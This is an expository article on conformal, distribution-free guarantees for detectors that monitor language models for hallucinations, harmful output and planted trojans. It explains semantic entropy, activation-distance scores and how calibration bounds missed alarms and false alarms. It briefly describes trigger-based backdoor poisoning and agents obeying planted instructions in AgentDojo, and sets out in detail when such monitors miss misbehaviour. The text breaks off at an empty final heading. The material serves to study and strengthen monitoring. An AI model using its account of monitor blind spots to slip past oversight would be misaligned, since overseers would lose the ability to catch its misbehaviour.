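# Distribution-free guarantees for unsupervised misbehaviour detectors in language models

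## What is an unsupervised misbehaviour detector, and what would a guarantee promise?

A misbehaviour detector is a program that monitors a language model (an AI system that produces text) and assigns a numerical score to each input, reply or run of actions. A higher score means a more suspicious case. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the operator may then block the reply, pass it to a human reviewer or have the model withhold its answer. Any such detector sometimes misses bad cases and flags good ones.

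Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for keeping an error rate below a level the user picks in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace it to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others between 1996 and 1999. For a detector, the method uses past examples to choose the threshold. The error that matters most for safety is failing to detect misbehaviour, and it is much less clear that conformal methods can bound this error when the detector was built without examples of misbehaviour.

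### Three kinds of misbehaviour

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an open-source model was asked three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Harmful output is text or action that could do damage, such as a reply with working instructions for making a poison.

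A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the models produced gibberish after a particular string of characters and wrote normally otherwise. This planted behaviour was harmless and easy to see, but an attacker would choose something less visible.

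The three differ in how easily an operator can collect examples. Hallucinations are common, and many questions have a reference answer to check them against. Harmful replies take more judgement to label. A trojan with an unknown trigger may produce no examples until someone uses the trigger.

### Building a score without examples

An unsupervised misbehaviour detector uses a score built without labelled examples of the misbehaviour. This avoids the assumption, needed when training a classifier on such examples, that future cases will follow the same patterns. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this assumption often fails in new situations or with errors that human labellers cannot spot.

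Their own score, semantic entropy, relies on the fact that a model without a firm answer tends to answer differently each time. The detector puts the same question to the model several times (ten in their main experiments), with random sampling switched on. A second language model then sorts the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally the detector computes the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. In the simplest version, with $p_c$ for the share of sampled answers in cluster $c$, the score is

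$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named G12D. If six answers out of ten named the first and four the second, the score would be 0.67. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30.

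This procedure needs no examples of hallucinations. However, it misses errors that a model makes consistently, because a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it every time and scores 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The clustering can also raise the score when the answers agree. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes in full and sometimes as a year only, the method split the answers into two meanings.

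Another approach looks at activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute while it processes text. The operator first runs the model on clean data, meaning examples believed to contain no misbehaviour, and records the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations. The covariance matrix describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. A new case with activations $x$ then gets as its score the Mahalanobis distance

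$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

This is ordinary distance rescaled by how much the activations vary on clean data. Suppose there are only two activations, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10 on clean data. A case 5 units from the mean along the first has a distance of 5, while a case 5 units from the mean along the second has a distance of only 0.5, because clean cases often lie that far out.

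Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tried the idea on models they had trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They fitted the mean and covariance on easy Alice questions, "without any examples of anomalous behavior", and then scored hard Alice and Bob questions. Their $x$ was a list of outputs from small classifiers attached to each layer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, also applied the formula to the activations themselves.

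The approach is most appealing for trojans because it doesn't require guessing the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that detectors look at a model's internals because an output can be checked against the truth, but the output alone doesn't show whether normal or abnormal processing produced it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists the same distance among scores for hallucination, and Johnston and colleagues mention earlier work that used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests.

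However, the distance measures how unusual the activations are. An honest answer to a hard question may lie far from clean data made up of easy questions, while a trojan that barely changes the activations may lie close to it. Johnston and colleagues tried many variants and found none that worked across all their models and tasks.

### Two uses of labels

Suppose the answer to a medical question has a semantic entropy of 0.67. The operator cannot tell from the formula alone whether that score should trigger an alarm. They also need to know what scores misbehaving and acceptable cases usually get.

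Labels can therefore be used to build the score or to set the threshold. "Unsupervised" means only that the score was built without them. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, notes that detectors based on repeated sampling may need no training, while uncertainty scores typically still need a calibrated threshold. Mallen and colleagues reported a ranking measure to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, and warned that picking one could be difficult when the clean data covers only easy cases.

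The kind of label used to set the threshold also determines which error the operator can control. Angelopoulos and Bates, for example, took a ready-made toxicity score for online comments and set the threshold using only non-toxic comments, so that at most 10% of future non-toxic comments would raise an alarm. The system caught 70% of the toxic comments in that dataset, but the method guaranteed only the 10% limit, which would have held even if the system had caught 7%.

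Clean data alone can limit false alarms, whichever score the detector uses. Limiting missed misbehaviour requires some information about how misbehaving cases score, which unsupervised detectors are meant to work without.

### The error rates and the promise

The *miss rate* is the share of misbehaving cases that raise no alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that raise one. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are misbehaviour. Neither error rate is defined in terms of the base rate, but the mix of true and false alarms an operator sees depends heavily on it.

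If a detector with the rates from the toxic-comment example, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 30%, checks 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, it raises an alarm on 70 of the 100 misbehaving cases and 990 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. About one alarm in fifteen is therefore real. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that benign prompts dominate realistic traffic, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable. Among the 8,940 cases that pass without an alarm, 99.7% are acceptable, only slightly more than the 99% expected with no detector.

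The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a task with ten independent chances to raise an alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5% at each chance, the probability of at least one false alarm during the task is 40%.

A guarantee of the conformal kind starts from a *calibration set*, held-out examples that the operator uses only to choose the threshold. The operator also picks a *target level*, usually written $\alpha$, which is the error rate he or she is willing to accept. For misses, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the promise would be that a new misbehaving case has at most a 10% chance of raising no alarm:

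$$P(\text{score} \le \text{threshold} \mid \text{misbehaviour}) \le \alpha$$

This is normally an *average guarantee*, meaning that the 10% is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the operator could have collected. An unlucky calibration set can give a threshold whose true miss rate is 15%. A *high-probability guarantee* is stricter and holds for all but a small fraction $\delta$ of possible calibration sets.

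Neither version guarantees the error rate within every subgroup. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that an average can be correct even if all the errors fall in one group. If a tenth of harmful replies were in Welsh, a detector could miss all of them and still meet its 10% limit on missed replies.

A detector with a poor score can satisfy its guarantee and still be useless. If the scores were random noise, missing at most 10% of misbehaving cases would require flagging about 90% of all cases. A bound on misses therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

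### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians call these guarantees distribution-free. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the method places no conditions on the shape of the data's distribution, such as smoothness or a bell curve. It also does not assume that the underlying model is good, and the result holds for any finite number of examples, however small. This suits detectors because nobody has a credible theory of how semantic entropies or activation distances should be distributed.

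The method does assume that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This means no one could tell from the scores alone which case was new. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, as are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call exchangeability a far weaker assumption than those usual in nonparametric statistics. They are right that it assumes little about the shape of the data, but it is a strong assumption about the world staying the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give a medical example in which half the calibration scans come from infants but only 5% of later patients are infants, so the guarantee no longer applies. The same problem arises with language models whenever a company calibrates a detector on a benchmark and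 then serves the public, or updates the model, or attracts a new kind of user.

A bound on misses requires past misbehaving cases to be a fair sample of future ones, even if ordinary traffic stays the same. For example, last year's harmful replies have to be representative of next year's, but people who want harmful replies have good reason to try something new.

### Ranking quality and error bounds

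Most papers on detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rather than a miss rate at a fixed threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, while Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, found values between 0.51 and 0.76 depending on the task and the model.

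AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, so it doesn't imply a particular miss rate. The made-up counts below are for two detectors, each tested on 100 misbehaving and 1,000 acceptable cases. Cases in the same row have the same score.

| Score | Detector A: misbehaving | Detector A: acceptable | Detector B: misbehaving | Detector B: acceptable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
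| Middle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Low | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |

Both detectors have an AUROC of exactly 0.90. Suppose the operator can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With detector A, alarms on high scores catch 80 of the 100 misbehaving cases, for a miss rate of 20%. With detector B, alarms on high scores alone produce a false-alarm rate of 10% and catch nothing, so the operator cannot raise any alarms and misses every misbehaving case.

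Suppose instead that the operator requires a miss rate of at most 5%. Detector B can meet this with a false-alarm rate of 10%, but detector A can meet it only by flagging every case. Which detector is better depends on the operator's requirement, so it can't be determined from AUROC alone.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general reason. For a fixed base rate, AUROC determines the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible alarm budget from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Both detectors in the table catch about 86% on that average. But an operator works at one budget, usually a small one, and most of the average comes from budgets larger than anyone would use.

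Gao found the same gap in real detectors. These were supervised classifiers trained on labelled activations, but the point about ranking applies to any score. On a test of recognising high-stakes inputs, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of those inputs at a threshold set to keep false alarms under 5%. Part of the shortfall came from a threshold that was stricter than necessary, since the actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7%.

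The result was starker on AgentDojo, a test suite in which AI agents (models that act by using tools) come across planted instructions in the material they read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent carried out the planted instruction. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The AUROC was also calculated over single attempts, whereas each case groups ten attempts at the same task.

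In another experiment, Gao trained a detector to predict when a model would refuse a request, optimizing specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC was 0.918, down from 0.934 for the earlier version, but at the threshold for 10% false alarms it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%. Gao had already looked at the test results by then and treats the finding as exploratory.

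## How does calibration turn a score into a bound on misses?

An operator with a collection of known misbehaving cases can turn any score into a detector with a bounded miss rate. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it works the same way for semantic entropy, activation distance or any other score.

### The rank argument

Suppose the operator has $n$ known cases of misbehaviour and did not use them to build or select the score. They set the threshold as follows:

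1. Sort the scores of the $n$ cases from lowest to highest, and write $s_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th lowest.
2. Multiply the target level $\alpha$ by $n+1$ and round down to a whole number $k$.
3. Raise an alarm on every new case that scores at least $s_{(k)}$.

With 199 known cases and a target of 5%, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and nine known cases fall below it.

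Now a new case of misbehaviour arrives, which makes 200 scores in total. If the 200 cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any position in the order. The detector misses it only if it scores below the tenth-lowest known case, and that would put it among the ten lowest of the 200. The probability of this is 10/200, or 5%. In general,

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

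When no two scores are equal, the probability of a miss is exactly $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only lower this probability, because a new case whose score equals the threshold raises an alarm, but they can also make the detector much less useful. Semantic entropy is 0 for every answer that the model repeats consistently. If ten of the 199 known hallucinations score 0, the threshold is 0 and the detector flags every answer.

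The same rule has another form, which uses a *conformal p-value*. For a new case with score $s$, this is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{known cases scoring at most } s\}}{n+1}$$

A small $p$ means that the score would be unusually low for misbehaviour. The detector raises an alarm whenever $p$ is greater than $\alpha$. If only three of the 199 known cases score as low as the new one, $p$ is 4/200, or 2%, and the case passes if $\alpha$ is at least 2%.

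*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to calibrate each class of cases separately, which lets the user control the equivalents of false-positive and false-negative rates. The rule above applies this method to the misbehaving class alone.

### Rounding and very small calibration sets

With 200 known cases instead of 199, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 10.05. Rounding down gives $k = 10$ and a miss probability of 10/201, or 4.98%. Rounding up gives $k = 11$ and a miss probability of 11/201, or 5.47%, which exceeds the 5% bound.

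A threshold at the eleventh-lowest of 200 known scores gives a miss probability of 11/201, or about 5.5%, because a new case can land in any of 201 positions among those scores, and eleven of them are below the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the threshold misses ten of the 200 known cases, which is exactly 5%. The error is larger in small sets. With 30 known cases, rounding 1.55 up to 2 gives a miss probability of 6.5%.

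With 18 known cases and a target of 5%, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 0.95, so $k$ is 0. Even the lowest known score is too high to be the threshold, since a new case would fall below it with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. The operator doesn't know how much lower a score could go, so the only threshold with a guarantee lies below every possible score, which means the detector has to flag everything. To avoid this, the operator needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ known cases, which is 19 for this target.

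### Warning systems in robotics

An early conformal guarantee on missed alarms came from robotics. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that about 30 examples of dangerous situations are enough to tune a warning system to miss, on average, at most 5% of such situations.

In the main application, a model predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and the score depends on how close it predicts they will come. The algorithm in effect rounds up, so its bound is $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$. The user compensates by lowering the target by $1/(n+1)$.

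Luo and colleagues calibrated with 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes, a set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. They also tested a system that warns when a robot is about to fail to pick up an object. It missed 5% of failures with a target miss rate of 5%, and 10% with a target of 10%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 11% to 4%.

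They then replaced the score in the grasping experiment with random noise. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. The rank argument does not involve acceptable cases, so it places no limit on false alarms, and even a useless score gets a valid bound on misses.

Luo and colleagues also proved that, with a very small number $n$ of examples, any method that uses only the order of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least $1 - (n+1)\alpha$ to keep misses below $\alpha$. With nine examples and a target of 5%, the minimum is 50%, even if the score separates dangerous from safe situations perfectly. A detector could reach this minimum by tossing a coin for each case. On heads it raises an alarm regardless of the score, and on tails it uses the lowest score among the nine examples as its threshold. This is better than flagging everything,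 but few operators would want to justify alarms raised at random.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied the bound to an alarm that would signal a test pilot to abort a manoeuvre. They simulated flights with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had a calibration set of 50 in which sideways acceleration exceeded a limit. The alarm had to come a quarter of a second before that point. The pilot would see the conformal p-value and abort when it rose above the target level. Over ten such calibration sets, each tested on 500 simulated flights, the average miss rate stayed below the target. Simulation solves the problem of collecting dangerous examples here, provided the real aircraft resembles a random draw from the simulated ones.

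### Conformal risk control

A miss is a yes-or-no error, but some errors have degrees. For example, a detector might catch three of the five harmful actions in an agent run. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such cases. The user chooses a loss, a number that measures how bad the error is. The loss must have a maximum value $B$ and never increase when the detector becomes more cautious.

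If $L_i(t)$ is the loss on known case $i$ with threshold $t$, the operator picks the highest $t$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Adding the extra $B$ amounts to assuming that the new case has the worst possible loss. An operator who knew the new case's actual losses could choose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at most $\alpha$. The real operator, who assumes the worst possible loss, never picks a higher threshold than this. Since a lower threshold cannot increase the loss, the real operator's expected loss is also at most $\alpha$.

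For ordinary misses, the loss is 1 if the detector raises no alarm and 0 if it does, and $B$ is 1. The condition becomes

$$\frac{\text{number of known cases missed} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

This allows at most $k-1$ misses among the known cases, and the highest threshold that meets this limit is again $s_{(k)}$. In the example with 199 cases, the detector misses nine, and $(9+1)/200$ is 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the graded version on images of the gut, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that a model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

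The guarantee depends on the condition that caution never increases the loss. Some losses violate this condition. For instance, the share of alarms that are false can go up or down as the threshold falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target. One remedy is to replace each loss with its largest value at the current threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the detector may become far too cautious if the original loss moves up and down a lot. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with applying the same correction to the average loss. Correcting the average gives a lower curve, but that method leaves out the $B/(n+1)$ allowance for the new case.

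*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. First, if the loss never increases with caution, the chosen threshold stays stable when one case is added to or removed from the data. Second, this stability gives the bound. A method for other losses can therefore have a guarantee if someone can prove its stability another way.

### From an average to a single calibration set

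The bounds so far hold on average, but an operator usually calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to every later case. For independent cases without ties, the true miss rate of that threshold varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, whose mean is $k/(n+1)$. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses this exact result as its reference point. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the original distribution of the scores does not affect this result because only their ranks matter.

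With 199 known cases and $k = 10$, the detector's miss rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across calibration sets. About 46% of calibration sets give a detector that misses more than 5% of misbehaviour.

The spread is much wider when calibration sets are small. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a classifier of tissue images to a target error rate of 10%, using only ten images each time. The average error rate was below 10%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the calibration sets gave an error rate above 15%, close to the 20% that the Beta formula gives. With 200 images per set, the problem disappeared. Kladny and colleagues argue that the average guarantee effectively assumes recalibration with fresh data before each round of use,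 which hospitals cannot do.

Whether an average guarantee is good enough depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will never be in more than one collision, so a driver cares only about the chance that the alarm will fail in that one collision. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry about failures that occur together. They nevertheless concluded that users need not be overly concerned, because the variance of the miss rate across 100 random splits was very low (0.0014 at a target of 6%). But this variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, which is more than half the target and roughly what the Beta distribution gives for 50 examples. An operator who runs one detector on millions of conversations is like the fleet owner, so the average guarantee is a weak basis for a safety claim.

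### The high-probability guarantee

A stricter rule limits the chance of getting a bad calibration set. Let $q$ be the score below which exactly a share $\alpha$ of all misbehaviour falls. The true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if the threshold $s_{(k)}$ is above $q$, and this happens only if fewer than $k$ of the known cases score below $q$. Each known case does so with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The number that do therefore follows a binomial distribution, and

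$$P(\text{true miss rate} > \alpha) \le \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The operator chooses the largest $k$ for which this sum is at most $\delta$. With 199 cases, a target of 5% and $\delta = 5\%$, this gives $k = 5$, since the sum is 2.7% at $k = 5$ and 6.4% at $k = 6$. The threshold moves down from the tenth-lowest score to the fifth-lowest, and the average miss rate falls to 2.5%, but the detector now also flags every acceptable case that scores between the two thresholds.

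Vovk proved this bound for conformal predictors in general. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) turned it into a method for controlling the more serious of the two types of error in any classifier that produces a score. When they instead chose a threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%, the true error rate was above 5% in about half of 1,000 simulated data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

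The operator can also find the same threshold with Clopper-Pearson intervals, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion from a count. Suppose a detector with a given threshold misses $m$ of $n$ known cases. The interval's upper limit is the miss rate at which $m$ or fewer misses would have probability $\delta$. The operator computes this limit for each threshold and takes the highest threshold whose limit is at most $\alpha$.

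*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) showed that an operator can try many thresholds on the same data and keep the best one without any correction. This would normally be a mistake, because each attempt is another chance to be lucky. Here, though, the true miss rate can only rise as the threshold rises, so it crosses $\alpha$ at a single point. An operator who ends up with a threshold that is too high must also have accepted a limit that was too low at that crossing point, which has probability at most $\delta$ however many thresholds they tried. The paper recommends the exact binomial limit whenever the loss is 0 or 1.

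The stricter guarantee also requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, whereas the average guarantee requires only that they be exchangeable.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticize several robotics papers for using the conformal theorem to certify the failure rate of a fixed system. The theorem applies to a procedure that chooses a threshold, and that procedure can choose a threshold that flags everything. For example, a detector that gives only a yes or a no and misses 20% of misbehaviour would nearly always have to flag everything when calibrated for a 5% miss rate. The guarantee would hold for that reason, but the original detector would still miss 20%. To estimate a fixed detector's miss rate, they recommend a binomial interval such as Clopper-Pearson. They also found that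 one of the robotics papers chose its parameters after seeing the data, although the theorem requires the user to fix them beforehand.

### How many examples are enough?

The smallest usable calibration set is one for which $k$ can be 1, so that the threshold is the lowest known score. For the average guarantee this requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$. For the high-probability guarantee, the sum above reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$, which gives

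$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln (1-\alpha)}$$

| Target miss rate | Known cases needed, average guarantee | Known cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

A guarantee at 95% confidence requires about three times as many examples as the average guarantee. Luo and colleagues describe a bigger gap, with $1/\alpha$ examples for the average guarantee and $1/\alpha^2$ for the high-probability one. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare errors. For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, it requires 600 examples even if the detector misses none of them, while the exact binomial calculation requires 59.

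Requiring higher confidence can still raise the false-alarm rate. When Luo and colleagues required 99.9% confidence with about 50 unsafe driving examples, the false-alarm rate was very high unless the target miss rate was large. This is because, by the formula, 12.9% is the lowest miss rate that anyone can guarantee at that confidence with 50 examples.

The numbers in the table are also minimums. At these sample sizes, a single unusual case with a very low score sets the detector's threshold. For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, the operator needs 93 cases to use the second-lowest score as the threshold instead.

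An operator who wants a separate guarantee for each type of misbehaviour needs the full number of calibration examples for every type. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers want an error estimate for each region of the aircraft but have few data points for some.

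All these figures count only misbehaving cases. If the base rate is 1%, an operator who labels random traffic must check about 5,900 cases to find 59 examples, and about 300,000 to find 2,995. Tong and colleagues had a similar shortage when they applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings. Their data had 6,365 observations, but a killing began in only 60. Their method sets aside half of those 60 to choose the threshold, and with 30 cases it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence. They suggested a 20% limit on the miss rate for researchers who could accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

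The operator doesn't have to calibrate on random traffic, because acceptable cases play no part in choosing the threshold. Luo and colleagues changed the proportion of unsafe examples in their data by deleting safe ones, and the results stayed much the same. The operator could therefore search for misbehaviour deliberately. But the cases it finds must be a fair sample of the misbehaviour the detector will face, and a search tends to find the kinds that are easiest to recognize.

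## Can misses be bounded without labelled examples of misbehaviour?

Clean data alone cannot bound misses. It can limit false alarms, but a detector that stays within that limit may still miss any share of the misbehaviour, from none to all. Bounding misses requires labelled examples of misbehaviour or a substitute, and every substitute relies on an assumption about how the detector scores real misbehaviour.

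### What clean data can bound

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from $n$ clean cases that played no part in building the score. For a new case with score $s$, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{clean cases scoring at least } s\}}{n+1}$$

This p-value is computed from acceptable cases rather than known misbehaviour, so a small $p$ now means that the score would be unusually high for an acceptable case. The detector therefore raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$.

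The proof is the same rank argument as for misses, now applied to clean cases. When all the scores are sorted from highest to lowest, a new acceptable case is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions, and without ties $p$ is its position divided by $n+1$. With $k$ again equal to $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, a false alarm requires one of the first $k$ positions, so

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

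Ties can only raise $p$, so they can prevent alarms but not cause them. With 999 clean cases and a target of 1%, the detector raises an alarm if nine or fewer clean cases score at least as high as the new one.

This guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, and the false-alarm rate from any one set follows the same Beta distribution as the miss rate did. Even with 1,600 clean cases and a 1% target, about 3% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 1.5%.

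The operator can also use clean data to limit the share of alarms that are false, without knowing the base rate. For a batch of $m$ new cases, the operator finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha j/m$, and flags the $j$ cases with the smallest p-values. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once. Bates and colleagues proved that it keeps the average share of false alarms to at most $\alpha$, even though all the p-values depend on the same clean cases. However, this guarantee does not bound misses, because a detector that never raises an alarm also meets it.

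### Why clean data cannot bound misses

Suppose a detector's threshold comes from clean data and the detector leaves some region of cases unflagged. It misses every case of misbehaviour if they all fall inside that region, and none if they all fall outside it. The clean data is the same in both situations, so the operator cannot use it to tell which one applies. Collecting more clean data doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the operator knows the distribution of acceptable cases exactly.

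A detector based on semantic entropy, for example, does not flag answers that the model repeats consistently. If a model's only errors were learned misconceptions that it repeated consistently, the detector would miss all of them, however it scored the model's correct answers.

A bound on misses that held for every kind of misbehaviour would have to cover misbehaviour that scores just like acceptable cases. Keeping misses below 5% would then mean flagging at least 95% of acceptable cases, as it would if the scores were random noise.

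*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for detectors of unfamiliar data in general. It proves that a theory of when such detection can be learned "is not distribution-free", so success depends on the distributions meeting certain conditions.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, note that most anomaly detectors with rigorous guarantees control only false alarms. Their method sets one threshold from normal cases and another from labelled anomalies, using the binomial rule for each. The bound on misses comes entirely from the labelled anomalies. The method flags cases above both thresholds, passes cases below both, and can abstain in between.

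### A hallucination detector with a bound on false alarms

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines four scores into one detector. The model answers each prompt 20 times. The scores are semantic entropy, a variant that clusters the answers differently, a spectral score based on the similarity between each pair of answers, and a lexical score based on the words the answers share. For each score, the detector computes a conformal p-value against 1,000 prompts that did not lead to hallucinations.

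Four scores give four chances of a false alarm, so the detector needs a stricter limit than $\alpha$ for each. It sorts the $K$ p-values and raises an alarm if, for any $j$, the $j$-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{K}\right)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

where $\epsilon$ is an allowance for the limited number of calibration prompts. With four scores, a target of 10% and $\epsilon$ close to 0, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. One very unusual score is enough for an alarm, and so are four moderately unusual ones. The sum of fractions makes the method valid however the scores depend on each other, which matters because all four use the same answers.

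By the theorem, with enough calibration prompts, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets. The number of prompts required depends only on $\alpha$, $\delta$, $\epsilon$ and $K$. There is no such theorem for misses. Li and colleagues write that the detection rate "cannot be theoretically guaranteed", because nobody knows the distribution of hallucinations.

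They instead measured detection rates on two sets of questions and four language models, with false alarms held at 10%. The table converts those rates to miss rates and gives the range across the four models.

| Score | Miss rate, CoQA | Miss rate, TriviaQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four combined | 29–43% | 9–18% |
| Spectral score | 32–39% | 11–15% |
| Semantic entropy | 43–49% | 13–24% |
| Lexical score | 27–60% | 43–70% |

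With the same limit on false alarms, the combined detector missed between 9% and 43% of hallucinations. Its main advantage is avoiding the lexical score's worst results. It improved on the spectral score alone by one to three percentage points in six of the eight combinations of model and question set, and did worse in the other two.

The theorem does not guarantee even the false-alarm rate in these experiments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 prompts are too few for a strong guarantee, and they adjusted the factor in front of $j/K$ until the measured false-alarm rate met the 10% limit.

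### When the clean data is not clean

The detector was calibrated on prompts that counted as clean, meaning that at least 18 of a prompt's 20 answers scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this threshold with human judgments and found that many hallucinated answers score above it. Some of the calibration prompts were therefore probably misclassified as clean.

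Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, showed that such contamination usually leaves the bound on false alarms intact but makes the detector miss more. Suppose that 20 of the 999 supposedly clean cases are hallucinations and that the score separates hallucinations from correct answers perfectly. A new hallucination raises an alarm only if its score is among the ten highest of the 21 hallucinations, including itself, which has a probability of 48%. The detector therefore misses more than half of new hallucinations, although it never raises a false alarm.

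Deleting the highest-scoring supposedly clean cases can push the false-alarm rate above its limit, because some of them are truly acceptable. Bashari and colleagues suggest that the operator label a small number of the highest-scoring cases, such as 50, and delete only the confirmed outliers. In the example, this would remove all 20 hallucinations. However, if outliers tend to score lower than clean cases, contamination can also push the false-alarm rate above its limit.

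### Planted cases and red teams

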